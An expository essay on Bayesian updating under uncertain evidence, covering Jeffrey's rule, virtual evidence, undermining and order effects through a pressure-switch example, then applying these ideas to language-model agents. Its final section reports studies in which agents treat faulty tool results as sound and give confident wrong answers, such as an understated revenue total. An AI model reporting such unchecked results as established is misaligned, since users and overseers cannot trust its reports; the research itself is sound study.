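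### Rewriting uncertain evidence as certain evidence

The dogmatist can reply that "red, 80%" is itself a message, and that the core system can be certain that it arrived. A commenter on Demski's essay made this point with a burglar alarm. A neighbour phones to say that the alarm is ringing. Pearl's method turns the call into a likelihood ratio for the alarm, but the listener could instead treat the call as an ordinary event and work out its probability given a burglary:

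P(call | burglary) = P(call | alarm) P(alarm | burglary) + P(call | no alarm) P(no alarm | burglary).

If the listener also has the corresponding figure for no burglary, conditioning on the call gives the same answer as Pearl's method. If the neighbour says she is 99% sure, the listener can condition on her saying so without adopting odds of 99 to 1, because she may often say "99%" and be wrong.

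*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) starts from a theorem by the statisticians Diaconis and Zabell on when an uncertain update can be explained as learning something with certainty. If the number of possibilities is finite, a single change of belief can be represented as conditioning in some larger space exactly when no possibility goes from probability zero to a positive probability. This requirement is very weak. Even a bit flip that changed a stored probability from 0.1 to 0.05 would meet it, provided the program rescaled the other probabilities to match.

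Huttegger proves a stronger result by considering all the new beliefs P₁, …, Pₙ that the agent might end up with. Conditioning in a larger space can represent the whole set exactly when the old belief is a weighted average of the possible new ones:

P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + … + BₙPₙ(w) for every possibility w,

where the weights B₁ to Bₙ are not negative and add up to 1. This is a general form of what philosophers call the reflection principle. The proof pairs every possibility w with a label for each possible outcome i and gives the pair the probability BᵢPᵢ(w). Conditioning on label i then produces Pᵢ.

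For example, suppose "red" has probability 0.5 and a glimpse will move it to either 0.8 or 0.2. Equal weights average to 0.5, so a larger space exists. Its four pairs have these probabilities:

- red with the first label, 0.4;
- not red with the first label, 0.1;
- red with the second label, 0.1;
- not red with the second label, 0.4.

Learning the first label gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the glimpse could only change the probability of "red" to 0.8 or 0.6, no weighted average of those values would equal 0.5, so no message could explain the update.

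The labels resemble Schwarz's imaginary propositions, and Huttegger likewise allows that the agent may be unable to grasp them. He treats the averaging condition as necessary for rational learning, but it isn't sufficient. A random fault that was equally likely to move the agent's probability for "red" from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2 would satisfy the condition without providing any information about the cloth.

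Huttegger relates the result to a disagreement between Jeffrey and the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis thought that they were advising different people. An ideal reasoner who never mistakes the evidence can only lose by hedging against mistakes, but a fallible one has good reason to hedge. The theorem brings the two kinds of reasoner closer, since one who uses Jeffrey's rule and meets the averaging condition has an ideal counterpart who conditions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton with two layers. Its engineer sees only beliefs that shift without being conditioned on anything, while the machine may be conditioning in a machine language the engineer can't read. According to Huttegger, this is possible only if the visible shifts satisfy the averaging condition.

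Demski accepts that one could add an event such as "the update of this size happened" to the belief space, but he replies that this describes the update without computing it. In ordinary conditioning, a reasoner identifies the event and then looks up how probable it was under each hypothesis. With the added event, the reasoner must first decide on the likelihoods and then invent an event to fit them.

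Demski concedes that the telephone call doesn't show this well. His better example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It calculates new beliefs by finding a point where many competing influences balance. There can be several such points, and the reasoner had no earlier opinion about which one the calculation would reach. A designer, by contrast, can study how often a sensor sends a given message in known conditions. His answer is therefore a good reason to allow uncertain updates from unfinished calculations, but a much weaker reason to allow them from cameras and pressure switches.

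The rewriting has also been used to extend a classical theorem, which holds that a rational agent should wait for free evidence before making a decision. The original version covers only evidence that the agent learns with certainty. Graves extended it to Jeffrey's rule in 1989 by adding propositions about the agent's own future probabilities, so that the agent could become certain of one of those. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* challenges this step and uses virtual evidence instead. In its example, Ann has read Tom's review of her thesis but isn't certain that the review calls it good. She can still judge how much more probable a favourable review would be if the thesis were good than if it weren't. If the possible pieces of virtual evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, her expected benefit from waiting is never negative. The paper argues that this requires much less of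 her than having opinions about her own later opinions.

### The input problem

Jeffrey's rule updates the rest of a reasoner's beliefs consistently when one probability changes, but it doesn't limit what the new probability can be. Someone could look at tea leaves, raise the probability of a stock market crash to 0.9 and apply the rule correctly. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* is an essay on what determines which propositions to adjust and what their new probabilities are.

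A person's new probabilities after an experience should depend on what they believed before, so the experience can't fix those probabilities by itself. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an experience fixes the likelihood ratios instead, which is how virtual evidence works.

Garber replied in 1980 with the case of a repeated glimpse. Someone sees a tablecloth in a dim room, and the probability that it is green rises from 0.2 to 0.4. An identical glimpse a moment later should change almost nothing, as with the second look at Schwarz's tablecloth. But the first glimpse multiplied the odds of green by 8/3, and applying the same ratio again raises the probability to 0.64, then to 0.83 after a third glimpse. The person could become practically certain that the cloth was green by staring at it for long enough, without learning anything new.

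The essay argues that the earlier beliefs can't prevent this, because a probability of 0.4 might come from the same glimpse a moment ago, from a different glimpse or from no glimpse at all. Remembering the first glimpse would help if the person could say exactly what it was like, but Jeffrey introduced his rule for people who can't. The problem remains even if the two glimpses aren't identical. If a cat has come out from under the table in the meantime, the second glimpse should still leave beliefs about the colour almost unchanged.

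Even for a single glimpse, the right ratio depends on other beliefs. A greenish appearance supports "the cloth is green" if the lamp is white, but may not if the lamp is coloured. The essay concludes that the propositions to be adjusted must cover the lighting and the state of the observer's eyes as well as the colour. Updating on colour alone would also, because of rigidity, make it hard to withdraw the conclusion after learning that the lighting was misleading. The original case for the rule was that people can't formulate the elaborate sentences that conditioning requires. That case is weaker if they need an elaborate list of possibilities instead. According to the essay, it is plausible but not proven that the input problem has no solution as long as the reasoner's beliefs concern only ordinary facts about the world.

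The same problem arises with the pressure switch if a module between the switch and the core system sends virtual evidence of 20:1 for high pressure every time it reads the switch. Like the filter that left out the condition of the switch, the core system then wrongly raises its probability of high pressure from 0.69 to 0.98 on the second reading. The module could instead send a relative likelihood for each of the four combinations of pressure and switch condition, with 0 for low pressure and a working switch and 1 for the other three. Multiplying by these values a second time changes nothing, because the first multiplication already ruled out low pressure with a working switch.

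But these four values are the observation model for the reading "high". To prevent double counting, the designer had to supply the same information that conditioning needs. This supports the dogmatist wherever a designer knows how the sensor works. A machine can also store each message with its source and time, so it avoids the problem of the person in the dim room who can't describe what the last glimpse was like.

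A designer who doesn't know how a module works can still measure how strong its reports are as evidence. Suppose the camera module reports "red, 80%" for 60 of 100 red cloths and 10 of 100 cloths of other colors. That report then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of red, regardless of the 80% figure. The designer can't tell from these counts whether a second report about the same cloth adds any evidence. To find out, the designer has to show the module each cloth twice and measure how often it repeats its mistakes.

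### Near-certainty in a falsehood

Repeated updates can also go wrong when every observation is of something new. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, describes a microbiologist, Freya, whose sample contains either strain A or strain B of a bacterium. A characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. Freya initially thinks the strains equally probable. The sample is in fact strain B, so all 40 of the different parts she inspects have the characteristic. Each time, she becomes 70% sure that she has seen it.

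After one update by Jeffrey's rule, her probability for strain A is 0.6. After ten updates it is 0.89, and after 40 it is 0.99. She becomes almost certain of the wrong strain, although on every inspection she thought the truth more likely than not. Even if she began with a probability of 0.99 for strain B, two inspections would reduce it to 0.53.

This happens because Jeffrey's rule favours whichever hypothesis predicts a frequency close to her level of confidence. Trpin proves that if her confidence in the characteristic never exceeds the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it, here 0.75, the hypothesis that gives it that probability becomes more probable at every step. If her confidence stays fixed between 0.75 and 1, her beliefs settle at the mixture of strains that predicts exactly that value. At a constant 90%, for instance, her probability for strain B approaches 0.6. Strain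 B ends up the more probable of the two only if her confidence is above 87.5%.

The result also holds when Freya's confidence varies. In another of Trpin's examples there are five possible strains, with frequencies of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and the true one is the 100% strain. Freya's confidence alternates between 90% and 60%, which averages 75%. After 250 inspections, she is 99% sure of the 75% strain. When her confidence varies at random between 70% and 80%, she still becomes 99% sure of that strain, but only after an average of about 6,850 inspections.

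One objection is that Freya's evidence was misleading, so the rule isn't to blame. Before her first inspection, she expected to find the characteristic with probability 0.875. An experience that leaves her at 0.7 lowers her confidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 3 against the characteristic. If 0.7 is her opinion after taking everything into account, she has received evidence for strain A. Huttegger's condition supports the same conclusion, because if she could foresee that every inspection would leave her at 0.7, her starting value of 0.875 would not be an average of her possible new beliefs.

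Trpin answers that evidence is misleading only if it makes the false outcome seem more likely than the true one, which never happens to Freya. Evidence that merely falls short of what someone expected doesn't count. He also describes someone who watches rolls of a die in dim light. All six faces are blue, but the observer thinks two of them might be red, and is 70% sure of blue after every roll. The observer's probability that the die is all blue then moves towards 0.1, whether it started at 0.5 or at 0.01. If it started at 0.01, every update brings the observer closer to the truth, but the final belief is still badly wrong.

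The objection is right about the arithmetic, but Trpin has identified a real danger for systems built from components that report confidence. If Freya's 70% describes the strength of each impression, virtual evidence of 7:3 is the right input. An impression of that strength has a relative probability of 0.7 under strain B and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 under strain A. Each inspection then favours strain B by 7 to 6, and after 40 inspections the probability of strain B is 0.998. The same 40 reports therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the system treats 70% as the strength of an impression or as a finished belief. A Bayesian network avoids this confusion because its parts pass likelihoods, not finished beliefs, back from the evidence.

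Trpin considers a different remedy, which is to apply Jeffrey's rule only when an observation seems significant given what the agent already believes. In his example, two people are each 99.9% sure of a die's colour, but one thinks it is red and the other thinks it is blue. They see a roll so poorly that either colour seems equally likely, and Jeffrey's rule moves both of them to 50%. Ignoring the roll would be more sensible. Virtual evidence would leave their beliefs unchanged, since an impression that fits both colours equally well has a ratio of 1. Trpin worries that judging significance by earlier beliefs could protect a strong but false belief. He also notes that replacing Jeffrey's rule with another rule can expose an agent to a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

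The figure of 0.998 depends on Freya's 40 impressions being independent given the true state of each part. If a smudge on the lens made every part look 70% likely to have the characteristic, whether or not it did, the true ratio for each inspection would be 1, and her probability for strain B should have stayed at 0.5.

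## Finding out later that an observation was faulty

If Freya discovers the smudge only after her fortieth inspection, she should withdraw her conclusion about the bacteria, even though a smudge is not evidence for either strain. Philosophers use the term "undermining" for learning that the source of an observation was unreliable, which should weaken what someone concluded from it. Ordinary contrary evidence, such as a gauge that reads "low", is evidence against high pressure. News that the pressure switch is stuck only removes a reason for believing that the pressure was high, since a switch is as likely to stick at high pressure as at low.

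In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule allows for undermining of the beliefs that come directly from experience. His main example was a jelly bean that looks red in a room that turns out to have red-tinted lighting. The argument works just as well for the switch:

1. Before the reading, the pressure and the condition of the switch are independent. Learning that the switch is stuck would leave the probability of high pressure at 0.1.
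2. After the reading "high", they should no longer be independent, because "the switch is stuck" should now count against "the pressure is high".
3. An update by Jeffrey's rule on the pressure alone is rigid, and a rigid update preserves independence.
4. The two therefore stay independent, and news that the switch is stuck can never lower the probability of high pressure.

The third step is a theorem, and Miller's *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019) gives a short proof. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the propositions that the update changes directly, exactly one of which is true. Here they are "the pressure is high" and "the pressure is low". Let S be "the switch is stuck", and write p for the old beliefs and q for the new ones. Then

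q(S) = Σᵢ q(S | Eᵢ) q(Eᵢ)
= Σᵢ p(S | Eᵢ) q(Eᵢ), by rigidity,
= Σᵢ p(S) q(Eᵢ), because S was independent of every Eᵢ,
= p(S), because the q(Eᵢ) add up to 1.

Rigidity gives q(S | Eᵢ) = p(S | Eᵢ). This equals p(S) because S was independent of every Eᵢ before the update, and p(S) = q(S). So S is still independent of every Eᵢ after the update.

### Two core systems and one stuck switch

Suppose two core systems receive "high" over a perfect line. The conditioning core includes the switch's condition in its model and conditions on the reading. The pressure-only core has a separate module that works out the new probability of high pressure, 0.69, and the core then applies Jeffrey's rule to the pressure alone.

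| Situation | Before the reading | Conditioning core | Pressure-only core |
|---|---|---|---|
| high pressure, working switch | 0.095 | 0.6552 | 0.6552 |
| high pressure, stuck switch | 0.005 | 0.0345 | 0.0345 |
| low pressure, working switch | 0.855 | 0 | 0.2948 |
| low pressure, stuck switch | 0.045 | 0.3103 | 0.0155 |

The two cores give the same probabilities to the high-pressure situations but differ on how a tank at low pressure could have produced the signal "high". A working switch would have sent "low", so the conditioning core rules out a working switch at low pressure, while the pressure-only core still gives that situation a probability of 0.29.

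A technician now reports that the switch is stuck. Each core discards the two rows with a working switch and rescales the others. The probability of high pressure becomes

0.0345 / (0.0345 + 0.3103) = 0.10 in the conditioning core, and

0.0345 / (0.0345 + 0.0155) = 0.69 in the pressure-only core.

The conditioning core returns to its original estimate, which is correct because a stuck switch reads "high" whatever the pressure. The pressure-only core keeps its full update from that worthless reading.

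If the technician reports that the switch works, the pressure-only core's probability of high pressure doesn't change either. It stays at 0.69, while the conditioning core's rises to 1. *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller, 2016) notes a similar case involving drugs that make colour vision more reliable. Because the pressure and the switch's condition are independent in the pressure-only core's probabilities, the core also can't use evidence about the pressure to diagnose its switch. When an independent gauge that errs 1 time in 100 reads "low", the conditioning core raises the probability of a stuck switch from 0.34 to 0.98, while the pressure-only core leaves it at 0.05.

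### Choosing what to update

Most of Weisberg's critics accept the theorem but reject his choice of propositions. According to Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to propositions for which rigidity clearly fails. The table shows this failure for the switch, where the probability that it is stuck, given low pressure, was 0.05 before the reading and should be 1 afterwards. Jeffrey's rule requires this probability to stay the same, so nobody should have applied the rule to the pressure alone. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* makes the same objection.

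The remedy is to apply the rule to all four situations, with the conditioning core's probabilities as the new values. Learning that the switch is stuck then lowers the probability of high pressure to 0.10, as it should. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also argues that the rule should be applied to the propositions that capture the direct impact of the evidence. A "high" reading directly rules out a working switch on a low-pressure tank, so that situation needs its own row.

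*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) gives a narrower reply, that rigidity doesn't have to hold for every belief at once. A reasoner can use Jeffrey's rule to update only the propositions for which it does hold. For example, if strain in the wall of the tank depends only on the pressure, the pressure-only core can safely infer the probability of strain from its 0.69, but it can't infer anything about the switch this way. The designer still needs to know which propositions are safe to update, and that depends on how the sensor works.

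Miller starts from Jeffrey's own procedure for an experience that affects several propositions at once, which is to list every combination of them and assign each a new probability. Miller includes anything that could undermine the conclusion among those propositions. The four new probabilities then already include the dependence between the pressure and the switch before the machine applies Jeffrey's rule, so rigidity can't prevent it.

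Separate probabilities for two propositions are not enough to determine how likely both are to be true. In Miller's example, someone becomes 70% sure that a ball is red and 90% sure that it is spherical, so the probability that it is both could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. The range is much wider for the switch. Suppose a module reports only that high pressure now has probability 0.69 and a stuck switch 0.34. The probability of both together could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34. If the switch then turns out to be stuck, the probability of high pressure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

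Weisberg objected in 2014 that an update rule is supposed to combine new evidence with background beliefs, but this kind of solution requires someone to combine them before using the rule. Miller admits that the theory then explains less, but he argues that Jeffrey's rule never did the combining. Five visible properties of a ball, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. It isn't plausible that a glimpse alone fixes the probability of each one, such as a punctured red ball that is not spherical, not dirty and not three feet to the left of the tree. Miller adds that Bayesians already need assumptions from outside the theory to rule out absurd starting beliefs.

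Miller is right that Jeffrey's rule always needed additional information, but a designer has to supply it. For the switch, that information is the observation model, and Jeffrey's rule only gives the same result as conditioning on the reading. For a camera module with no observation model, Miller's proposal specifies which numbers the designer needs but not how to find them.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, thinks that Weisberg's demand is unreasonable. In his version, Sophia glances at a sock, and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red, and Weisberg expects her to return to 0.1. But if the glance changed only her belief about the sock, she doesn't know that the change came from her eyes. As far as she can tell, it might have come from hearsay, clairvoyance or "a lapse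 of rationality", so learning about the lighting gives her no reason to reverse it.

The pressure-only core is in Sophia's position, since it received a new probability without any record that the switch was responsible. Huttegger's method of rewriting such a change as learning a label leads to the same diagnosis, because the label would favour high pressure by 20 to 1 whether or not the switch was stuck. The core therefore behaves as if another instrument, unaffected by the switch, had indicated high pressure. This is consistent, and Huber concludes that the paradox may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but doesn't show that the rule is invalid. The limit is severe for a machine, because Weisberg's point that almost any perceptual belief can be undermined also applies to almost any conclusion from a sensor.

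### A rule for evidence that depends on a theory

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, accepts Weisberg's criticism and proposes another rule. In his example, Sabeen is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal. Otherwise there is a trick light, which is equally likely to make the cube look red or green whatever its colour. The cube looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it isn't, she has no evidence about the colour. Gallow has her update separately under each background theory tᵢ, using the evidence eᵢ that she would have if the theory were true, and then average the results:

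P_new(H) = Σᵢ P(H | tᵢ and eᵢ) P(tᵢ).

The probability of a red cube becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If she then discovers the trick light, the probability falls back to 0.5.

This is different from learning that the cube is red if the lighting is normal. Conditioning on that would lower her probability of normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. It would fall by the same amount if the cube looked green, so a bookmaker could profit whichever colour she saw. Beforehand, he could charge her $99 for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, and afterwards he could buy it back for $90.

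The rule gives the wrong answer for the pressure switch. If the switch works, the evidence is that the pressure is high, and if it is stuck, there is no evidence, so the probability of high pressure comes out as 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.955 instead of 0.69. The rule never changes the probability of a background theory, so the probability that the switch is stuck stays at 0.05, although the reading should have raised it.

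Gallow recognized this limitation and extended the rule so that theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on. "Working" and "stuck" agree that the switch sent "high", a message that had a probability of 0.1 if the switch was working and 1 if it was stuck. The probability of a stuck switch therefore rises to 0.34, and the probability of high pressure becomes 0.69. In this example, the extended rule gets the right answer because it treats the reading as certain, as the dogmatist recommends. Huber and Miller both show that Gallow's rules are special cases of Jeffrey's rule, applied to combinations of theories and evidence. The advantage of Gallow's rules is that they specify some of the numbers Jeffrey's rule leaves open.

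Gallow also argues against the dogmatist. Suppose Sabeen conditions on "the cube appears red". She can then take account of news about the lighting, but not of news that someone has given her a drug that makes her misjudge how things appear to her. She could condition on "the cube appears to appear red" instead, but another fault could make that false too. The equivalent in a machine is a fault that alters its record of a reading after the reading arrives. A core that gave probability 1 to "the switch sent 'high'" can't lower that probability when someone finds the fault.

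### Order or background beliefs

Weisberg argued that the usual ways of updating beliefs, including conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, can't satisfy both "holism" and "commutativity". Holism is the view that the right response to an experience depends on background beliefs, which is why losing one of those beliefs can undermine a conclusion. Commutativity means that the same experiences should lead to the same final beliefs, whatever order they come in.

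The switch example shows why. Suppose a module multiplies the odds of high pressure by a likelihood ratio after each reading, without updating anything else. The ratio could be fixed at 20, or it could depend on the core's current belief about the switch. If it depends on that belief, it is 20 when a stuck switch has probability 0.05, and 1 when the switch is certainly stuck. The table gives the probability of high pressure after both the reading and the technician's report.

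| Method | Reading first, then "stuck" | "Stuck" first, then reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio always 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ratio chosen from current beliefs | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Conditioning core | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the system uses a fixed ratio, the order of the observation and the technician's report doesn't matter, but only because the system ignores the report. If it instead chooses the ratio based on its current beliefs, it takes the report into account only when the report arrives before the observation.

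*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* describes a theorem that Wagner proved in 2002 and Weisberg used in his argument. Suppose someone applies Jeffrey's rule first to one set of propositions and then to another. Under some weak conditions, the order makes no difference if and only if each update multiplies the odds by the same ratios whether it comes first or second. Weisberg concluded that order independence requires fixed ratios, which would prevent background beliefs from affecting the update. The essay replies that he assumed each experience always affects the same set of propositions. For example, a glimpse of a tablecloth might normally be informative about its colour, but someone who already knows it is green might learn only about the lighting.

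The conditioning core avoids the dilemma because its observation model stays fixed, so the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Background beliefs still affect the result through the probabilities of the four situations. This solution is harder to apply when nobody can write such a model. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* argues that the problems of order and of choosing inputs become more pressing once we recognise how much depends on background information.

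### Keeping the raw reading

Gallow's rule also depends on the order of the evidence if the reasoner applies it to each new piece in turn. Gallow fixes this by having the reasoner keep its initial beliefs and all its evidence, and recompute its current beliefs from them, rather than keep only its current beliefs and update those. For ordinary conditioning, the two methods give the same result as long as the reasoner never loses any evidence.

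A machine that discovers faults in its readings has another reason to recompute its beliefs. A core that keeps only its current beliefs can't undo the effect of a reading it treated as certain. One that logs its readings can exclude the faulty one, even if it was once treated as certain, and recompute from its initial probabilities using the remaining readings. No rule of conditioning justifies excluding a reading, so the designer has to decide which discoveries allow it.

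A system can do less computation by storing the likelihood ratio of each reading and dividing it out if the reading turns out to be bad. This works for a single "high", where the odds go from 20:9 back to 1:9. It can fail when one reading affected the interpretation of another. Suppose the switch appears to send "high" twice. The first message multiplies the odds by 20 and the second by 1, because even a stuck switch would repeat itself. The first message later turns out to have been a technician's test signal. Dividing out its 20 leaves a probability of 0.1, but the second message was genuine and should now multiply the odds by 20. Recomputing from the log gives the correct probability, 0.69.

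The log also needs to record how each piece of information arrived. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) describes someone who learns that at least one of two tossed coins has landed heads. If the person reads on a sign that the coins didn't both land tails, the probability of two heads is 1/3. If the person instead saw one coin land heads but couldn't tell whose it was, the probability is 1/2. These cases look the same in a log that records only "at least one head". Yablo uses them to argue for an update rule that isn't rigid, though he grants that one could add the circumstances to the evidence instead. A machine can do that by logging each message with its source and time.

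### A fault nobody foresaw

The conditioning core handled a stuck switch well because its designer had included one in the model. Suppose instead that an electrician crossed two cables, so the core has been receiving messages from the switch on a neighbouring tank. The two tanks are identical but independent. The designer never thought of crossed cables, so none of the four situations includes them. The core receives "high" and assigns high pressure a probability of 0.69. Since the message came from the wrong tank, the correct probability is 0.1.

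If the core has kept only its current beliefs when the electrician reports the mistake, it has no proposition about the crossed cables to condition on. An engineer could add one, but she would have to decide how it relates to the core's existing beliefs. Crossed cables don't affect the pressure, so she would probably make the two independent, and the core would stay at 0.69 when it learned about the cables. In this case the conditioning core does no better than the pressure-only core.

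If she has the initial probabilities and the raw reading, she can add crossed cables to the observation model and rerun the calculation, which gives 0.1. If there is only an even chance that the cables were crossed, the result is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.39. Both weights stay at 0.5 because "high" was equally probable whether or not the cables were crossed.

Storing the readings doesn't help until someone finds the fault, and the core's own diagnosis may be wrong. Suppose the pressure in this tank is low and the independent gauge correctly reads "low". The model's only explanation for a false "high" is a stuck switch, so the core gives that a probability of 0.98. Its probability of high pressure falls to 0.02, which is reasonable but for the wrong reason. A technician then inspects the switch on this tank and finds that it works. The model now has no explanation for a false "high",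 so the core becomes certain that the pressure is high and the gauge is wrong.

A spare row for unknown faults would prevent this. Suppose the designer had assigned a probability of 0.001 to "the message has nothing to do with this tank" and assumed that such a message would be "high" half the time. After the same three pieces of news, the probability of high pressure would be 0.69 instead of 1, and a second independent gauge reading "low" would lower it to about 0.02.

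## What language-model agents take as given

In the tank examples, a designer wrote the observation model by hand. Nobody writes one for a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ)

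for every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a bare model of this kind as stateless, because it maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent is such a model inside a loop that lets it act and accumulate information. The context is everything the model receives at a given step. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, write the context at step t as

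cₜ = (s, q, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where s is the developer's instructions, q is the user's question, each r is a passage of the agent's own reasoning, each a is an action such as a web search, and each o is what came back. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, they enter the context as more tokens. For pictures, an encoder typically turns the image into lists of numbers that the model processes alongside the text.

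The model computes with all of these inputs as given. It has no way to represent a token as 90% likely to have arrived, so the dogmatist's boundary claim is true of it by construction. It can still treat the information in the tokens as unreliable. If a tool returns "pressure: high", the model may write that the gauge looks broken, since people in its training text often doubt their gauges. Whatever observation model it has is spread through associations like these, so nobody can look up the probability it gives to a stuck switch. The formula guarantees consistent probabilities for strings of tokens, but not consistent beliefs about tanks. Researchers therefore have to test how much an agent relies on each kind of input.

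An agent that keeps its whole context has an advantage over a core system that stores only its current beliefs. The model works from all the earlier tokens at every step, so later information that an old tool result was wrong can change how the model uses that result.

### The agent's own words as evidence

The agent itself produces the reasoning and actions in its context, but a model that has only learned to predict text may treat them as someone else's. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) explains why this leads to false conclusions.

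Suppose a model learns from the logs of an operator who can see the pressure gauge on a tank. The operator opens the relief valve on 95% of the occasions when the pressure is high and 5% of those when it is low. The logs record the valve but not the gauge. If the pressure is high 10% of the time, an entry that reads "opened the valve" is good evidence:

P(high | opened) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

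Now the model controls the valve and can't see the gauge. It imitates the logs by opening the valve at random 14% of the time. Once "opened the valve" is in its context, it predicts what follows as if the pressure were high with probability 0.68. But its choice didn't depend on the pressure, so the probability of high pressure is still 0.1.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. The agent updates on what it observes after an action, but not on the fact that it chose the action:

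P(state | actions, observations) ∝ P(state) × Πᵢ P(oᵢ | state, everything before oᵢ).

The formula still counts a loud hiss after the valve opens as evidence of high pressure, because "everything before oᵢ" includes the actions. It leaves out the probability of each action given the state, which was 0.95 or 0.05 for the operator, depending on the state, and is 0.14 in both states for the model. This analysis applies most directly to models that only imitate others. Developers now also train agents on their own attempts, as Zhu and colleagues do. In records of those attempts, the agent's decision to open the valve doesn't depend on the hidden gauge, so the misleading association should weaken.

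An agent can also mistake its own guess for an established fact. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that had to solve a six-step puzzle. One step was to identify a company from clues about its founding and headquarters. On its fifth turn the agent settled on Coca-Cola, but the answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods. It therefore looked for a band from Atlanta instead of San Diego, searched for more than thirty turns for a song that doesn't exist, and gave up. Its full history was still in its context, so it could have gone back to the wrong step at any time.

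Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when an agent keeps its conclusions in a permanent store. In their main experiment, the store began with ten records of a figure for an invented company. Nine of the records gave a false figure that differed from the true one by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent retrieved eight records at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store, from which nothing was ever deleted.

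In 173 of 220 runs across five fairly small models, the records in the agent's store were mostly false by the end. Hardly any runs ended with a roughly even mix of true and false records. In two runs with the same model, the agent first retrieved seven false records and one true one each time. It answered with the true figure in one run, which ended with only 7% of the store false, and with the false figure in the other, which ended with 99% false.

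If a share f of a store's n records is false, and the agent gives a false answer from the store with average probability g(f), then each new record changes f by about (g(f) − f)/n on average. The false share therefore tends to grow when g(f) is greater than f. This average doesn't explain how individual runs end, because g was below f at the start for four of the five models, and most of their runs still ended up false. Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for this and rejected them.

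The agent's new records contain no new information, since it derived them from the old ones, but it counts them as further evidence at the next retrieval. The module that sent a ratio of 20 to 1 after every look at the same switch caused the same double counting. Early corrections helped most. Without corrections, 47% of runs ended up mostly false. Replacing 15 of the agent's 150 answers with the truth lowered this to 40% if the true answers came last, 33% if they were spread evenly and 20% if they came first. One true record reduces the false share of the initial store from 9/10 to 9/11, but it barely changes the share in a store of 150.

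Larger models had the same problem. The store ended up mostly false in 85% of their runs, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these rates depend heavily on the set-up. Few real stores start out 90% false, and retrieving records by similarity instead of at random changed the rate by as much as 50 percentage points.

### False results from tools

A tool can fail with an error message, or it can return a wrong value that looks normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two by running six models through 24 tasks, such as booking travel, trading and managing files, with at most one fault injected per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. With silent faults, the call succeeded but the result was wrong in some way, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list that was missing an item. A separate model, which wasn't told whether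 there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, although Kraishan notes that the test environments produce some genuine errors.

The agent complained about 58.8% of wrong values but also about 26.8% of sound ones, so a complaint is only about 2.2 times as probable when the value is wrong. If 1 in 20 results is silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 10%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 3%, so an operator would learn little from the agent's complaints.

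Neither an instruction to check each result nor extra reasoning before each answer improved detection. Models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though they changed their plans more often. The judge based its decision on what the agent said next, so it may have missed doubts the agent never stated.

In Kraishan's test, agents missed the silent faults, but this had no measurable effect on how the tasks ended. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and runs with silent faults stayed within that variation. But each fault occurred only once and left the underlying data intact, so the next call to the tool worked normally.

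Lasting faults did more visible damage in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. Among the fault types, the rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. When a tool denied access to a file, the rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of runs the agent admitted that it had no answer or gave none.

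In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, but the agent's arithmetic was right for the data it had. Its mistake was to treat a partial table as complete, which is a different fault from inventing a figure that no tool returned and needs a different remedy.

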